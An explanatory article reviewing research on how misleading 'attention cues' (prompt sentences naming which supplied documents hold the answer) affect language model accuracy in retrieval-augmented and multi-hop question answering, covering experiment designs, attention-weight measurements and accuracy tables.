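# Misleading Attention Cues in Prompts: Their Effect on Language Model Accuracy and When Models Resist Them

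## What an attention cue is

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should follow a given input, called the prompt. Prompts often contain more than a question. A lawyer might paste in a contract, or a search program might add a dozen web pages, so that the model can answer from material that was not in its training data. An attention cue is a sentence in the prompt that says which part of the supplied text holds the answer, for example "The answer is in Document 3 and Document 9". If the cue is correct, the model doesn't have to search for the answer. A wrong cue points to the wrong part of the text, although the answer is still in another part. The resulting loss of accuracy ranges from severe to none, depending on the questions and the model.

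Language models use evidence less reliably at some places in a long prompt than at others. *Can We Instruct LLMs to Compensate for Position Bias?* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2024) introduced the attention cue to test whether a plain instruction could make up for this. The cue had two sentences, one stating which document contained the answer and one telling the model to treat that document as its main reference. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) extended the cue to two documents and tested what happens when it is misleading.

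### A prompt with a cue in it

One question in the 2026 study concerns Lloyd Dane, an American racing driver. Here is a shortened version of the prompt, with document numbers chosen for illustration:

> Answer from the documents alone and keep the answer short. **The answer is in Document 3 and Document 9. Use these two documents as the main reference.**
>
> Question: Which county does Lloyd Dane's birthplace belong to?
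>
> Document 3: *Lloyd Dane.* A NASCAR driver from Eldon, Missouri …
>
> Document 9: *Eldon, Missouri.* A city in Miller County …
>
> Document 14: *Minsk Region.* A region of Belarus …
>
> (and fifteen more)

Dane was born in Eldon, which is in Miller County, so the answer is Miller County. The sentences in bold are a correct cue because they name exactly the documents that hold the needed evidence. If the numbers were 14 and 17 instead, the cue would be wrong, because it would name only documents without that evidence. The rest of the prompt would stay the same, with the pages on Dane and Eldon in the same places. A cue that named Documents 3 and 14 would be half-correct.

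Researchers call a document that contains needed evidence a gold document, and any other supplied document a distractor. In their main 2026 experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave their models 18 documents per question, two of them gold. The Dane question is also a multi-hop question, which needs facts from two or more documents. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2025) describes the gold documents for such a question as those that answer its single-step questions. For the Dane question, these are where Dane was born and which county that town is in. A gold document is not always strictly needed. When Huang and colleagues removed the document for the first step, accuracy fell, but the models still got a fair number of questions right, presumably by guessing or by a shortcut.

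The Dane question is a chained question, meaning that its steps have a fixed order. A model must know the town before it can look up the county. In a parallel question, a model can find the facts independently and then combine them. The 2026 study also has a parallel question, about an invented health app: how much time passed between the start of its test phase and the release of a certain report? A model can find either date first.

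### How a search system could write a wrong cue

In an experiment, the researcher knows which documents are gold and makes the cue wrong on purpose. Outside the laboratory, the most likely source of a cue is software. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fills the prompt with passages before the model answers. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) divides this process into four steps. The system cuts documents into chunks, retrieves the chunks closest to the question, ranks them again and keeps the best, and passes those to the model. The second ranking can introduce errors of its own, which the paper puts in a separate class.

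*Re3Rank* (2026) points out that labels marking the relevant passages exist for training and evaluation, but not when the system is answering a live question. The ranking program therefore has to rely on similarity, which is a poor guide to quality. For example, according to *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a system that measures only similarity may be unable to tell a peer-reviewed clinical guideline from an AI-generated post on the same topic.

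In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) measured how distracting an irrelevant passage is by giving a model only that passage and the question, then recording the probability that the model answers instead of declining. They called a passage a hard distractor if that probability exceeded 0.8. With retrievers that compare meanings, over 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages. Stronger retrieval systems returned more of the relevant passages but also more harmful distractors.

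Many systems also attach a verdict to what they retrieve. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) describes corrective RAG, in which an evaluator scores each passage from −1 to 1. If any passage scores above an upper threshold, the system treats the retrieval as correct. If every passage scores below a lower threshold, it discards them all and searches the web. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, studied systems that pass such verdicts on to the model as confidence scores and notes on where a passage came from. They report that models prompted to use the confidence scores did so correctly and still answered worse, but the effect looks small. Adding confidence scores together with notes on conflicting sources lowered the models' score by 0.005 on a set of dated facts and raised it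 by 0.010 on a multi-hop set, and neither change was larger than its standard error.

A confidence score can easily be turned into a written cue. Zhang and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2024, when they suggested distributing a model's attention by relevance scores or by confidence in the source. They also noted the difficulty that somebody must first work out where the answer is. If the ranking program has put a hard distractor on top, a cue built from its scores will be wrong. This last point is an inference from these works taken together, and the numbers above don't measure how often it would happen.

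Some programs already add emphasis to text automatically. *SelfElicit* (2025) puts text markers around sentences that a program classifies as evidence and adds an instruction to read them carefully. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs*, trained a small model to place such markers for a larger one. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, their system, HiLight, raised the share of exactly correct answers from 55.6% to 60.6%, while markers placed at random lowered it to 52.1%. Random markers sometimes land on real evidence, so they are milder than a cue that is wrong throughout. Of the questions that the larger model answered correctly without markers but incorrectly with HiLight's, Li and colleagues attributed 16.5% to emphasis on passages that did not decide the answer.

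### Three meanings of "attention"

The "attention" in "attention cue" can be confused with a model's attention weights. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or fragments of words). To compute the next token, a transformer combines information from the tokens before it, and an attention weight is the number that sets how much an earlier token contributes. A model has many sets of these weights because it has many layers, each with several "heads" that compute their own weights. Within one head, the weights on the text before a given token add up to one.

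To find out how much weight a whole document receives, Huang and colleagues sum over its tokens:

$$\mathrm{GA}_{l,h}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{y\in Y}\mathrm{Attention}_{l,h}(x,y)$$

*Y* is the block of text that receives the weight, such as Document 3, and *X* is the block that gives it, such as the words of the answer. *l* and *h* are the layer and the head, and |*X*| is the number of tokens in *X*. If Document 3 has 100 tokens and each answer token gives each of them a weight of 0.002, the document receives a fifth of that head's total. In the 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues used a variant that also divides by the document's length, so that a long document would not look important just because of its length. They then compared each document's share with and without the cue.

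A written cue is text in the prompt, and typing it does not modify the model itself. The cue may well shift the model's attention weights, but researchers have to measure whether it does, as both the 2024 and 2026 studies did.

In the everyday sense, a reader who attends to a page takes in what it says. People also apply this sense to language models, which blurs the other two senses, because a document can receive a lot of weight and still contribute little to the answer. Weight and contribution do seem to be somewhat related. Huang and colleagues found that attention weights peak higher when a model's answer is right. They put the same question to a 7-billion-parameter model with the documents in several orders and kept the answer that came with the highest peak. This raised accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%, a useful gain, though about two thirds of the answers were still wrong.

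### Other ways to mislead a model

An attention cue names a place to look, not an answer. If the prompt for the Dane question had said "I think it's Cole County", that would have been an answer cue. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tests wrong hints of this sort. The difference matters because a model can repeat a wrong answer cue without reading anything, but a wrong attention cue contains no answer to repeat, so the model still has to get one from somewhere else.

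A false document also differs from a wrong attention cue, which misdirects the model but leaves the documents accurate. If one of the eighteen documents stated that Eldon lies in Cole County, the prompt would contain two answers, and the model would have to decide which source to believe. *The SMeL Test* (2025) tests this with pairs of trustworthy and dubious sources, and no model it tested consistently trusted the right one.

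Lastly, every prompt in these experiments contains plain irrelevant text, and how much harm it does depends on its subject. Cuconasu and colleagues cite earlier work in which passages on unrelated subjects did not affect answers, but passages on the right subject that lacked the answer made them worse. In their own test, a single hard distractor lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 6 percentage points, with no cue pointing to it. The Minsk page in the Dane prompt is probably harmless unless a cue points to it.

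### Position bias

The cue was meant to correct position bias, a model's tendency to use evidence better at some places in the prompt than at others. "Lost in the Middle" made this bias widely known in 2023. It moved the one document containing the answer through a long list of documents and found that models did best when that document was near the beginning or the end. For GPT-3.5, then a leading model, accuracy could drop by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle.

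That figure is now out of date. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 20 documents and newer models. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. Most models still did somewhat worse in the middle, but those that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering performed almost evenly across positions. Some of the improvement may come from an easier test, because the 2026 prompts were filled with irrelevant documents drawn at random, whereas the distractors in the 2023 data were relevant to the question. The paper does not discuss this difference.

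Position bias may matter even less in working RAG systems. Cuconasu and colleagues tried several ways of ordering the retrieved passages, including orders designed to suit a model's bias, and none did significantly better than shuffling. They explain that good passages and hard distractors both rank near the top, so an order that favours one also favours the other.

It is too early to call positional bias solved. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) surveys findings that the bias varies with the model, prompt length and task, and multi-hop questions seem to increase it in small models. Zhang and colleagues divided their 18 documents into beginning, middle and tail buckets of six each. Moving both gold documents from the beginning to the tail lowered the score of one model, Ministral-8B, by 14.75 points on questions drawn from Wikipedia. A model may therefore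 neglect the documents it needs even without a misleading cue.

### Obeying and being right

A model that follows instructions usually gives the user what they want, but if the instruction is a wrong cue, it may not. The cue's first sentence is a false claim about where the answer is, and its second is an instruction based on that claim. Someone who asks about Lloyd Dane and points to the page on Minsk presumably still wants to know the county.

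A model given a wrong cue could keep to the named documents and report that they contain no answer. That would be true of those documents, and the prompt in the 2026 study allows the model to declare a question unanswerable. But the scoring compares the reply with "Miller County", so this reply is marked wrong. Another model could search the remaining documents, answer correctly and perhaps mention that the cue was wrong. This would not strictly break the instruction, because a "main reference" need not be the only one, though Zhang and colleagues do not offer this reading. The accuracy measure therefore favors a model that departs from the cue, and a low score under a wrong cue may reflect following the cue as much as an inability to find the answer.

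*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) uses cruder instructions. It gives small models the same task twice, asking once for the right answer and once for a wrong one, and concludes that evaluations should report competence and obedience separately. An ordinary request can also contain false information. For example, one prompt in *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) asks the model to explain why GPT-4 has 10 trillion parameters.

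The closest parallel to a wrong attention cue comes from programming. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gave five code-writing models a wrong diagnosis of the bug they had to fix. The models did worse with it than when they relied on their own reasoning. Yet when asked only to judge whether the diagnosis identified the real cause, the same models overwhelmingly recognised that it did not. Evidently, a model can follow a wrong diagnosis even when it is able to recognise the error, at least when nobody has asked it to check.

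A correct answer despite a wrong cue is just as hard to interpret. The model may have processed the cue and discounted it, which is what "filtering" means here, or the cue may never have influenced it. The score would be the same in either case.

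## How a written cue changes where a model looks

Researchers can tell from a model's scores whether it used a cue if they move the cue and the evidence separately, as Zhang, Meng and Collier did in 2024. Their preprint, *Attention Instruction*, covers five open models that anyone can download and run, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-chat, Llama-3, Tulu-2 and two versions of Mistral-Instruct. The version published that November added Gemma-2-9b and a closed model, GPT-4o-mini.

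### Moving the cue and the evidence separately

The study used 2,655 questions from the data behind "Lost in the Middle". They are real search queries from the NaturalQuestions collection, such as when computers became widespread in homes and schools. Each prompt contained one gold document and either two or eight distractors, none longer than 100 tokens. A search program chose the distractors, so they were on the same subject as the question. A reply counted as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it.

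The five open models answered 26% to 43% of the questions correctly without any documents, and 84% to 92% with only the gold document. A model that followed a wrong cue completely could therefore still get some questions right from memory.

For each question, Zhang and colleagues varied the gold document's position and the position the cue named. With three documents, the gold document came first, second or third. With nine, it came second, fifth or eighth, the middle of each group of three. Combining the three true positions with the three named positions gives a grid of nine cells, and the cue is correct in the three diagonal cells and wrong in the other six. If a model follows the cue, accuracy should rise on the diagonal and fall elsewhere. If the cue has no effect, accuracy in every cell should match accuracy without a cue.

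The cue could describe a position in words, such as "the beginning part of the search results", or refer to a label, such as "document 2". The documents were labeled with numbers, with position words or not at all.

| Cue names | Labels on the documents | Effect on the open models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "the beginning part" | none | little or none |
| "the beginning part" | numbers | little or none, apart from a slight gain from correct cues in Llama-2-chat |
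| "document 2" | numbers | gains from correct cues, losses from wrong ones |
| "the beginning" | "beginning", "midsection" or "tail" | the same pattern, slightly weaker than with numbers |

Llama-2-chat reacted most strongly to numbers. A correct cue raised its accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and a wrong cue lowered it by as much as 25 points when the gold document came first. This asymmetry makes sense if the model usually found the right document among three without a cue, because a correct cue would then add little.

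Tulu-2, a further-trained version of Llama-2, lost less accuracy under wrong cues. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its longer context window and different training data may be the reason. Tulu-2's accuracy also rose slightly whenever the cue named Document 1, wherever the gold document was. So a cue can affect accuracy in some way other than by pointing to the right text, though Zhang and colleagues do not explain how. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose with correct cues and fell sharply with wrong ones, which suggests that the effect was not limited to small open models.

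### Why a cue needs a label

The first and last rows of the table use almost the same cue, but in the last row the word "beginning" also appears in front of a document. In the nine-document prompts, three neighbouring documents shared each word, and the cue shifted accuracy for the whole group. This implies that a cue must refer to a label in the text, which can be a number or a word and need not be unique. Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment with the numbers reversed, so that Document 1 came last, to check that the cue, and not the usual order of the numbers, caused the effect.

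They concluded that language models have no awareness of relative position, but their results for GPT-4o-mini are less clear. The main text of the published version includes this model in that conclusion, but the appendix describes a diagonal pattern for it in prompts without labels, as one would expect if the model could follow "the beginning part" unaided.

Later work makes the general conclusion look too strong. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models short lists of facts, such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear", and recorded how a model's internal state changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. The change depended on the order of the facts, not on the names. Zhou then averaged the change over many lists and added it to the model's state while it processed a question about a new list of four facts. This made Qwen2.5-7B answer with the fact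 at the intended place 84% of the time, compared with 54% for a Gemma model and 36% for a Llama model. Random changes of the same size almost never worked. These models do keep track of order, at least in short lists. In 2024, models probably failed to connect words like "midsection" with that internal order, although Zhou did not test such words.

Newer models can also find some items by counting. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify the item at a given place in a list of letters or words. In lists of 20, the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was right 84% of the time when counting from the start but only 16% when counting from the end. Larger models were nearly perfect from the start but still unreliable from the end. Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time, misidentified the second-to-last of four letters in 27% of trials.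 If models handle documents like list items, a cue such as "the third document" might now work without labels, but "the second-to-last document" would be less reliable.

Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) used a cue that names documents by number. For this cue, it is still safest to print each document's number in the prompt. Their Wikipedia prompts have a number in front of every document, but their published templates for the news questions show none.

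### How a model could find "Document 7"

Research on how models look up facts in a prompt suggests why a label helps. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models lists like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question about one of the people or foods. To find out how a model retrieved the answer, they ran it on two lists, copied part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checked which answer it gave. They designed the lists so that each possible retrieval method would produce a different answer.

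Models combined three methods to find the answer. One uses an item's position in the list, such as second. Another, which the paper calls lexical, uses a matching word. If the question mentions Ann, the model retrieves what appears with "Ann". The third uses a direct internal pointer to the answer. In lists of 20 items, position worked well near the beginning and end but was imprecise in the middle, where the model often chose a neighbouring item. In the model studied most closely, position accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle of the list. The matching word gave a sharp signal for one item.

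The 2025 paper *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes how this kind of retrieval can work inside a transformer. According to the paper, the model stores one copy of a reference with the content to be retrieved and another where it will use the content. When the two copies match, an attention head carries the content forward.

A printed "Document 7" would give the model a word to match, whereas "the midsection" without a label leaves it with only position, which is a less precise signal in the middle. This is an inference from experiments on names and foods, but the layout of the prompts is consistent with it. Information in a transformer only flows forwards, so a model can match by word only if the word comes before the content, as a label at the head of a document does. The comparison is uncertain because Gur-Arieh and colleagues put their questions after the list, while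 Zhang, Meng and Collier put the cue before the documents, where a model could use it while processing each one. The lexical signal also weakened when there was a lot of filler text between the items, so a label may have less effect over a long document.

Distance matters less when a cue repeats the exact wording of the text it points to. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) planted a seven-digit code next to a distinctive word in a long text. When the question described that word without repeating it, every model found the code at least 90% of the time when it was a thousand tokens back. When the code was much further back, the models almost always failed, and the largest (70 billion parameters) failed in all 82 attempts. When the question repeated the word, every model still found the code at that distance. A cue that gives a document's number repeats exact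 text in the same way.

Going from a document's content to its number is harder. *Ref-Long* (2025) gives models a set of numbered documents and asks for the numbers of those that mention a given subject, such as a basketball player. Every model tested showed significant performance gaps at 24,000 tokens, a moderate length. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B, also tested in the 2026 cue study, decides whether to attach a citation like "[1]" to an answer. The decision relied heavily on whether the document and the question contained the same name. On 6,808 multi-hop questions, the model cited exactly the right set of documents in only 0.1% of cases, though the strict format requirement probably made this figure too low. Amplifying the parts of the model involved in citing raised the figure to 2.4%.

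If a model connects numbers and documents through such surface matches, it could link a wrong cue to the named document whether or not that document is relevant. The attention weights from 2024 are consistent with this.

### Attention weights in 2024

To see what the cue did inside a model, Zhang and colleagues measured the weights at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the first token of its reply. For each layer, they averaged over the attention heads and then over the tokens of each document:

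$$M_{l,d}=\frac{1}{H\,|d|}\sum_{h}\sum_{i\in d}a_{l,h,i}$$

Here *a* is the weight that token *i* receives in layer *l* and head *h*, *H* is the number of heads, and |*d*| is the number of tokens in document *d*. The result is the average weight per token. The researchers also calculated this average for the instruction and the question.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the average attention weights for ten random examples with one of the Mistral models, in the same grid as the accuracy scores. The cue affected the early layers most. The document named in the cue gained weight whether or not it was the gold document, while the weight on the others fell or stayed the same. This increase became smaller as the gold document moved towards the end of the prompt. When the cue was correct, the question also gained weight, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model uses the question more.

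This is the most direct evidence that a wrong cue affects a model's internals, but it comes from ten examples on a single model. Written instructions may not always have this effect. *Steering Where to Listen* (2026), which studied models that process sound as well as text, found that a written instruction to focus left the total share of attention on the audio largely unchanged, while a direct intervention in the model's internal states did change it. The study measured attention to the audio as a whole, so it could not detect a shift from one part of a recording to another.

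### Attention maps in 2026

The 2026 study has larger samples and a different measure. Zhang and colleagues started from the same average and divided it by the total for all the documents in that layer:

$$\tilde{M}_{l,d}=\frac{M_{l,d}}{\sum_{d'}M_{l,d'}}$$

The shares of the 18 documents add up to one. The maps show each document's share with a correct cue minus its share without a cue. Suppose all the documents start with an equal share of about 5.6% and the cue raises Document 1's share to 7.6%. Its entry in the map is then 0.02, or two percentage points, and the other 17 documents together lose the same amount. A second set of maps averages over layers instead and gives the shares for each head.

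The attention maps cover Qwen2.5-7B with the gold documents in first and second place, averaged over 100 questions about invented news. With the written cue, the gold documents received a larger share of attention and the rest received less. The increase was spread evenly across the heads and concentrated in the deep layers. A second set of 100 examples, from Wikipedia questions, showed the same pattern. For the news questions, this suggests that the model could connect "Document 1" with the first article, whether through a printed number or by counting.

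In the 2024 results, the early layers reacted most. The two results may not conflict, because the models and measures differed. The 2024 maps show raw weight, which can change most in layers that already give documents a lot of weight. Dividing by each layer's total removes the effect of that starting weight, so a layer that gives the documents little weight can still show a large change in how it divides that weight among them.

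The choice of examples limits what can be learned from the 2026 maps. The sampling program first took every question that the model got wrong without a cue and right with the correct cue, then filled the remaining places with questions it got right both times. The maps therefore leave out every question that the model got wrong with the cue, including those it had got right without it. Attention may have shifted just as much in these failures, which would mean that the shift is not enough to produce a right answer, but there are no maps of failures to check this.

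The position of the gold documents also matters. *Attention Basin* (2025) found that models tend to give more attention to the start and end of a block of documents. The gold documents in the maps come first and second, so the maps show what a cue adds where attention is probably already high, but not whether it increases attention to documents in the middle, which was the cue's original purpose. The maps also do not include wrong cues, so the evidence that a misleading cue draws attention to the wrong document is still the ten-example grid from 2024.

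Finally, the maps cover only the first token of the reply. The Wikipedia prompt asks for a fixed format that begins with a curly bracket and then states whether the question is answerable. If the maps measure the very first token, that token is the bracket, and the model may distribute its attention differently when it writes the answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. It argues that earlier work, which found that a small subset of heads copies information from long texts, overlooks how retrieval changes as the model writes.

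### From attention to accuracy

The prompts with and without a cue are otherwise the same, so the cue must cause both the shift in attention weights and the change in accuracy. But this does not show that the shift causes the change in accuracy, because the cue could affect each separately. Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further, writing that the shift confirms a failure "driven by a lack of attention". They also acknowledge that a correct cue narrows the search from 18 documents to two, which might make the facts easier to combine as well as to find.

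Researchers have long disagreed about how much attention weights explain. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments from 2019 in which very different attention patterns produced identical predictions. In other experiments, removing words with high weights often changed little, while removing words with low weights was sometimes disastrous. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most of this debate concerned models that classify text. The results may therefore not carry over fully to models that generate text.

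Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, studied models that generate text. They counted a passage as influential if removing it made the model's reply much less likely, and tested whether attention weights could predict this. Weights averaged over all heads and layers predicted influence poorly for one of their models, Phi-3.5-mini. When the researchers instead learned how much weight to give each head, the predictions were about as good as those from methods that repeatedly remove passages. Attention weights therefore contain information about influence that a plain average can hide. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found that a small set of heads identifies the passage an answer comes from. An even shift across all heads, as in the 2026 maps, would include many heads that contribute little to finding the answer.

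A stronger test would change the attention weights directly. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) describes a method that could do this. It adds a learned adjustment to selected heads to raise or lower their attention to the relevant text, and the effect on accuracy is then measured. With a wrong cue, the method could shift attention back to the gold documents while the misleading sentence stayed in the prompt. If accuracy recovered, the diverted attention would be at least part of the cause. If it did not, the cue would have to be lowering accuracy in some other way, for instance by making the model give less weight to evidence it had already found.

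## The cost of a wrong cue on Wikipedia questions

A wrong cue can disrupt more in a question with two gold documents than in the single-document questions of 2024, because the model must find both documents and connect them. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested two-document questions on Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B, Qwen3-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They later added Qwen2.5-32B to check a larger model.

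### The design of the experiment

Each prompt contains 18 documents. Documents 1 to 6 form the beginning bucket, 7 to 12 the middle and 13 to 18 the tail, but the prompt does not mark these divisions. The cue has the same wording as in the Lloyd Dane example, except that its second sentence repeats the document numbers.

In the Spread test, both gold documents are in the same bucket. One is always the bucket's first document, and the other comes one to five places later. For example, when the evidence is at the beginning, the gold documents are Document 1 and one of Documents 2 to 6. In the Cross test, the gold documents are in different buckets, at the same place in each, such as Documents 3 and 15.

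A wrong cue in the Spread test copies the pattern of the gold documents into another bucket. If the evidence is in Documents 1 and 4, the cue names either 7 and 10 or 13 and 16, and the reported accuracy is the average for the two. The spacing and the place within the bucket stay the same, so neither can explain a difference between a correct cue and a wrong one. In the Cross test, only one bucket has no gold document, and the wholly wrong cue names two random documents from it. (The Cross test also has two half-correct cues.)

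The Spread test has 15 placements of the evidence and four cue conditions: no cue, a correct cue and two wrong ones. The Cross test has 18 placements and five conditions. Together they make up the 150 runs per model that Zhang and colleagues report. The distractors keep a fixed order, and the models always choose the most probable next token, so the replies involve no deliberate randomness.

### Two sets of Wikipedia questions

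The main set is *MuSiQue*, from which the study takes 1,246 two-hop questions. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) designed it to prevent models from answering by skipping a step. They started with single-step questions about Wikipedia text and looked for pairs in which the answer to one appears in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, who is named in the question "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" The answer to that is Hifikepunye Pohamba. Crowd workers then merged each pair into one natural question, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

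Before merging a pair of questions, Trivedi and colleagues hid the linking name in the second question and gave that question to trained models with ten paragraphs. They dropped the pair if the models could still find the answer, since this meant the first step was unnecessary. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this test. The distractors are also hard to rule out, because a search program picked them from the gold paragraphs of other questions for their similarity to the one being asked. Human readers scored 78.0 out of 100 on a measure that gives credit for partly matching answers.

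2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) is built more mechanically. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated its questions from templates and Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples such as (La La Land, distributor, Summit Entertainment). Zhang and colleagues report results for two of 2Wiki's four question types, both chained.

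The study has 2,685 compositional questions, which state both steps, such as "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?" It also has 736 inference questions, which state a single relation that the model must break into steps. For example, to find Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandfather, a model must first look up his mother and then her father. 2Wiki supplies only ten paragraphs per question, so a prompt with 18 documents needs eight more. If those eight are less closely related to the question than the original distractors, the right documents may be easier to spot.

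### Losses on two-hop questions

Without a cue, Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 41.58% of compositional questions with evidence at the beginning. A wrong cue lowered this by 13.58 percentage points, about a third of its correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B started at 34.56% and lost 2.12 points. Both models had the same questions, documents and cues, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the model.

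Qwen2.5-32B, which Zhang and colleagues tested on the first 600 MuSiQue questions, had the largest drop in accuracy. The table compares it with three smaller models on 2Wiki's inference questions. Each cell gives the percentage correct without a cue, then with a wrong cue, then the change in percentage points.

| Model and questions | Evidence at the beginning | Evidence in the middle | Evidence in the tail |
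|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, MuSiQue | 38.22 → 19.00 (−19.22) | 32.00 → 21.11 (−10.89) | 32.78 → 28.72 (−4.06) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 2Wiki inference | 30.03 → 17.57 (−12.45) | 11.96 → 8.88 (−3.08) | 10.28 → 8.74 (−1.54) |
| Qwen3-8B, 2Wiki inference | 20.02 → 13.99 (−6.02) | 8.11 → 5.82 (−2.29) | 6.20 → 5.41 (−0.79) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2Wiki inference | 7.56 → 7.16 (−0.41) | 5.03 → 4.82 (−0.20) | 5.57 → 5.71 (+0.14) |

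With evidence at the beginning, Qwen2.5-32B lost half of its correct answers when given the wrong cue. A correct cue there raised its accuracy to 47.06%, so changing two numbers in the prompt moved accuracy by 28 points. With evidence in the tail, a correct cue raised accuracy by 11.94 points and a wrong one lowered it by only 4.06, or about 24 questions out of 600. Zhang and colleagues ran significance tests for correct cues but not for wrong ones, so a loss of this size may be partly due to chance.

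Wrong cues lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy only slightly, but this is poor evidence of resistance because the model had few correct answers to lose. A model that answers 5% of questions correctly cannot fall by more than five points. Correct cues roughly doubled Qwen's accuracy at every placement, so it was clearly using the cues.

Measuring each loss as a share of the starting score helps with this problem. Qwen3-8B lost 6.02 points when the evidence was at the beginning and only 2.29 when it was in the middle, but these losses were 30% and 28% of its correct answers, so the cue was about as harmful in both cases. Llama's loss on compositional questions was small even as a proportion, at 6% of a reasonably high starting score.

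### Where the cue points

Low starting scores do not explain the differences between placements for Qwen2.5-32B. It did about equally well without a cue whether the evidence was in the middle or the tail, yet a wrong cue cost it more than twice as much in the middle. In the Cross test its three starting scores are even closer together, between 30.50% and 31.83%, and the losses vary more:

| Gold documents in | Wrong cue points to | Qwen2.5-32B, MuSiQue | Qwen2.5-14B, 2Wiki compositional |
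|---|---|---|---|
| beginning and middle | tail | −16.50 | −11.54 |
| beginning and tail | middle | −6.50 | −7.75 |
| middle and tail | beginning | −4.33 | −4.53 |

Both models lost the most accuracy when the cue pointed to the end of the prompt. One possible reason, which Zhang and colleagues do not discuss, is that the documents named in the cue are then close to where the model writes its answer, while the real evidence is much earlier. But this design moves the evidence and the cue's target together, so it can't separate their effects. Ministral-8B, however, lost slightly more when the cue pointed to the beginning.

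An average loss over all placements can be misleading in practice. If the pattern holds outside these prompts, a system whose cues tend to name late documents could do much worse than the average for Qwen2.5-32B.

### Longer chains and an exception

Zhang and colleagues also tested 757 three-hop and 405 four-hop MuSiQue questions. They put all but one of the gold documents at the beginning and the other in the middle or the tail. The wrong cue named as many documents as there were gold ones, all from the bucket that held no gold documents, so a four-hop question came with four wrong document numbers.

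| Model | Three-hop, last document in the middle | Three-hop, last in the tail | Four-hop, last in the middle | Four-hop, last in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | −10.57 | −8.58 | −10.86 | −11.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.66 | −6.60 | −4.69 | −5.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.03 | −1.98 | +2.22 | +1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.91 | −1.71 | −2.96 | −0.74 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.45 | −1.19 | −0.74 | −0.74 |

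Longer chains did not consistently increase the loss in accuracy, although each extra step might give the cue another chance to do harm. Qwen2.5-14B lost about as much on four-hop questions as on three-hop ones, and Qwen3-8B lost less. A model that can follow four steps may be better at returning to the right documents. The four-hop questions could also be easier in other respects, since Qwen3-8B answered more of them correctly than three-hop questions even without a cue.

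Llama's accuracy on four-hop questions rose under a wrong cue, from 18.27% to 20.49% with the last document in the middle and from 15.80% to 17.04% with it in the tail. These gains amount to only nine more correct answers in the first case (83 instead of 74) and five more in the second (69 instead of 64). If the cue had changed whether 41 answers were right, with each change equally likely to help or hurt, a net shift of nine or more in either direction would happen about one time in five.

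Zhang and colleagues also tested how much a trivial change to the cue affects accuracy. They reversed the order of the numbers, so that "Document 3 and Document 9" became "Document 9 and Document 3". Across two models and two question sets, this changed accuracy by 1.15 points on average and by as much as 5.22. For Llama on MuSiQue the average change was 0.69 points, and a gain of one or two points is not far above that.

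Still, chance may not be the whole explanation, because Llama's accuracy rose more on 2Wiki inference questions with evidence in the middle and the tail. There, a wholly wrong cue raised it from 11.46% to 14.90%, and a correct cue raised it to 23.96%. Perhaps any cue, even a wrong one, makes Llama less likely to call a question unanswerable, because the cue implies that an answer exists. The study offers no direct evidence for this, but counting how often the model declined to answer would test it.

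### The weakest link

The results without a cue help explain why a model might be easy to mislead. Ministral-8B answered 29.71% of MuSiQue questions correctly with both gold documents at the beginning and 18.67% with both in the middle. With one in each position, it scored 21.54%, below the midpoint of 24.19%. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link, because a model needs both documents and the one it is more likely to miss limits its accuracy.

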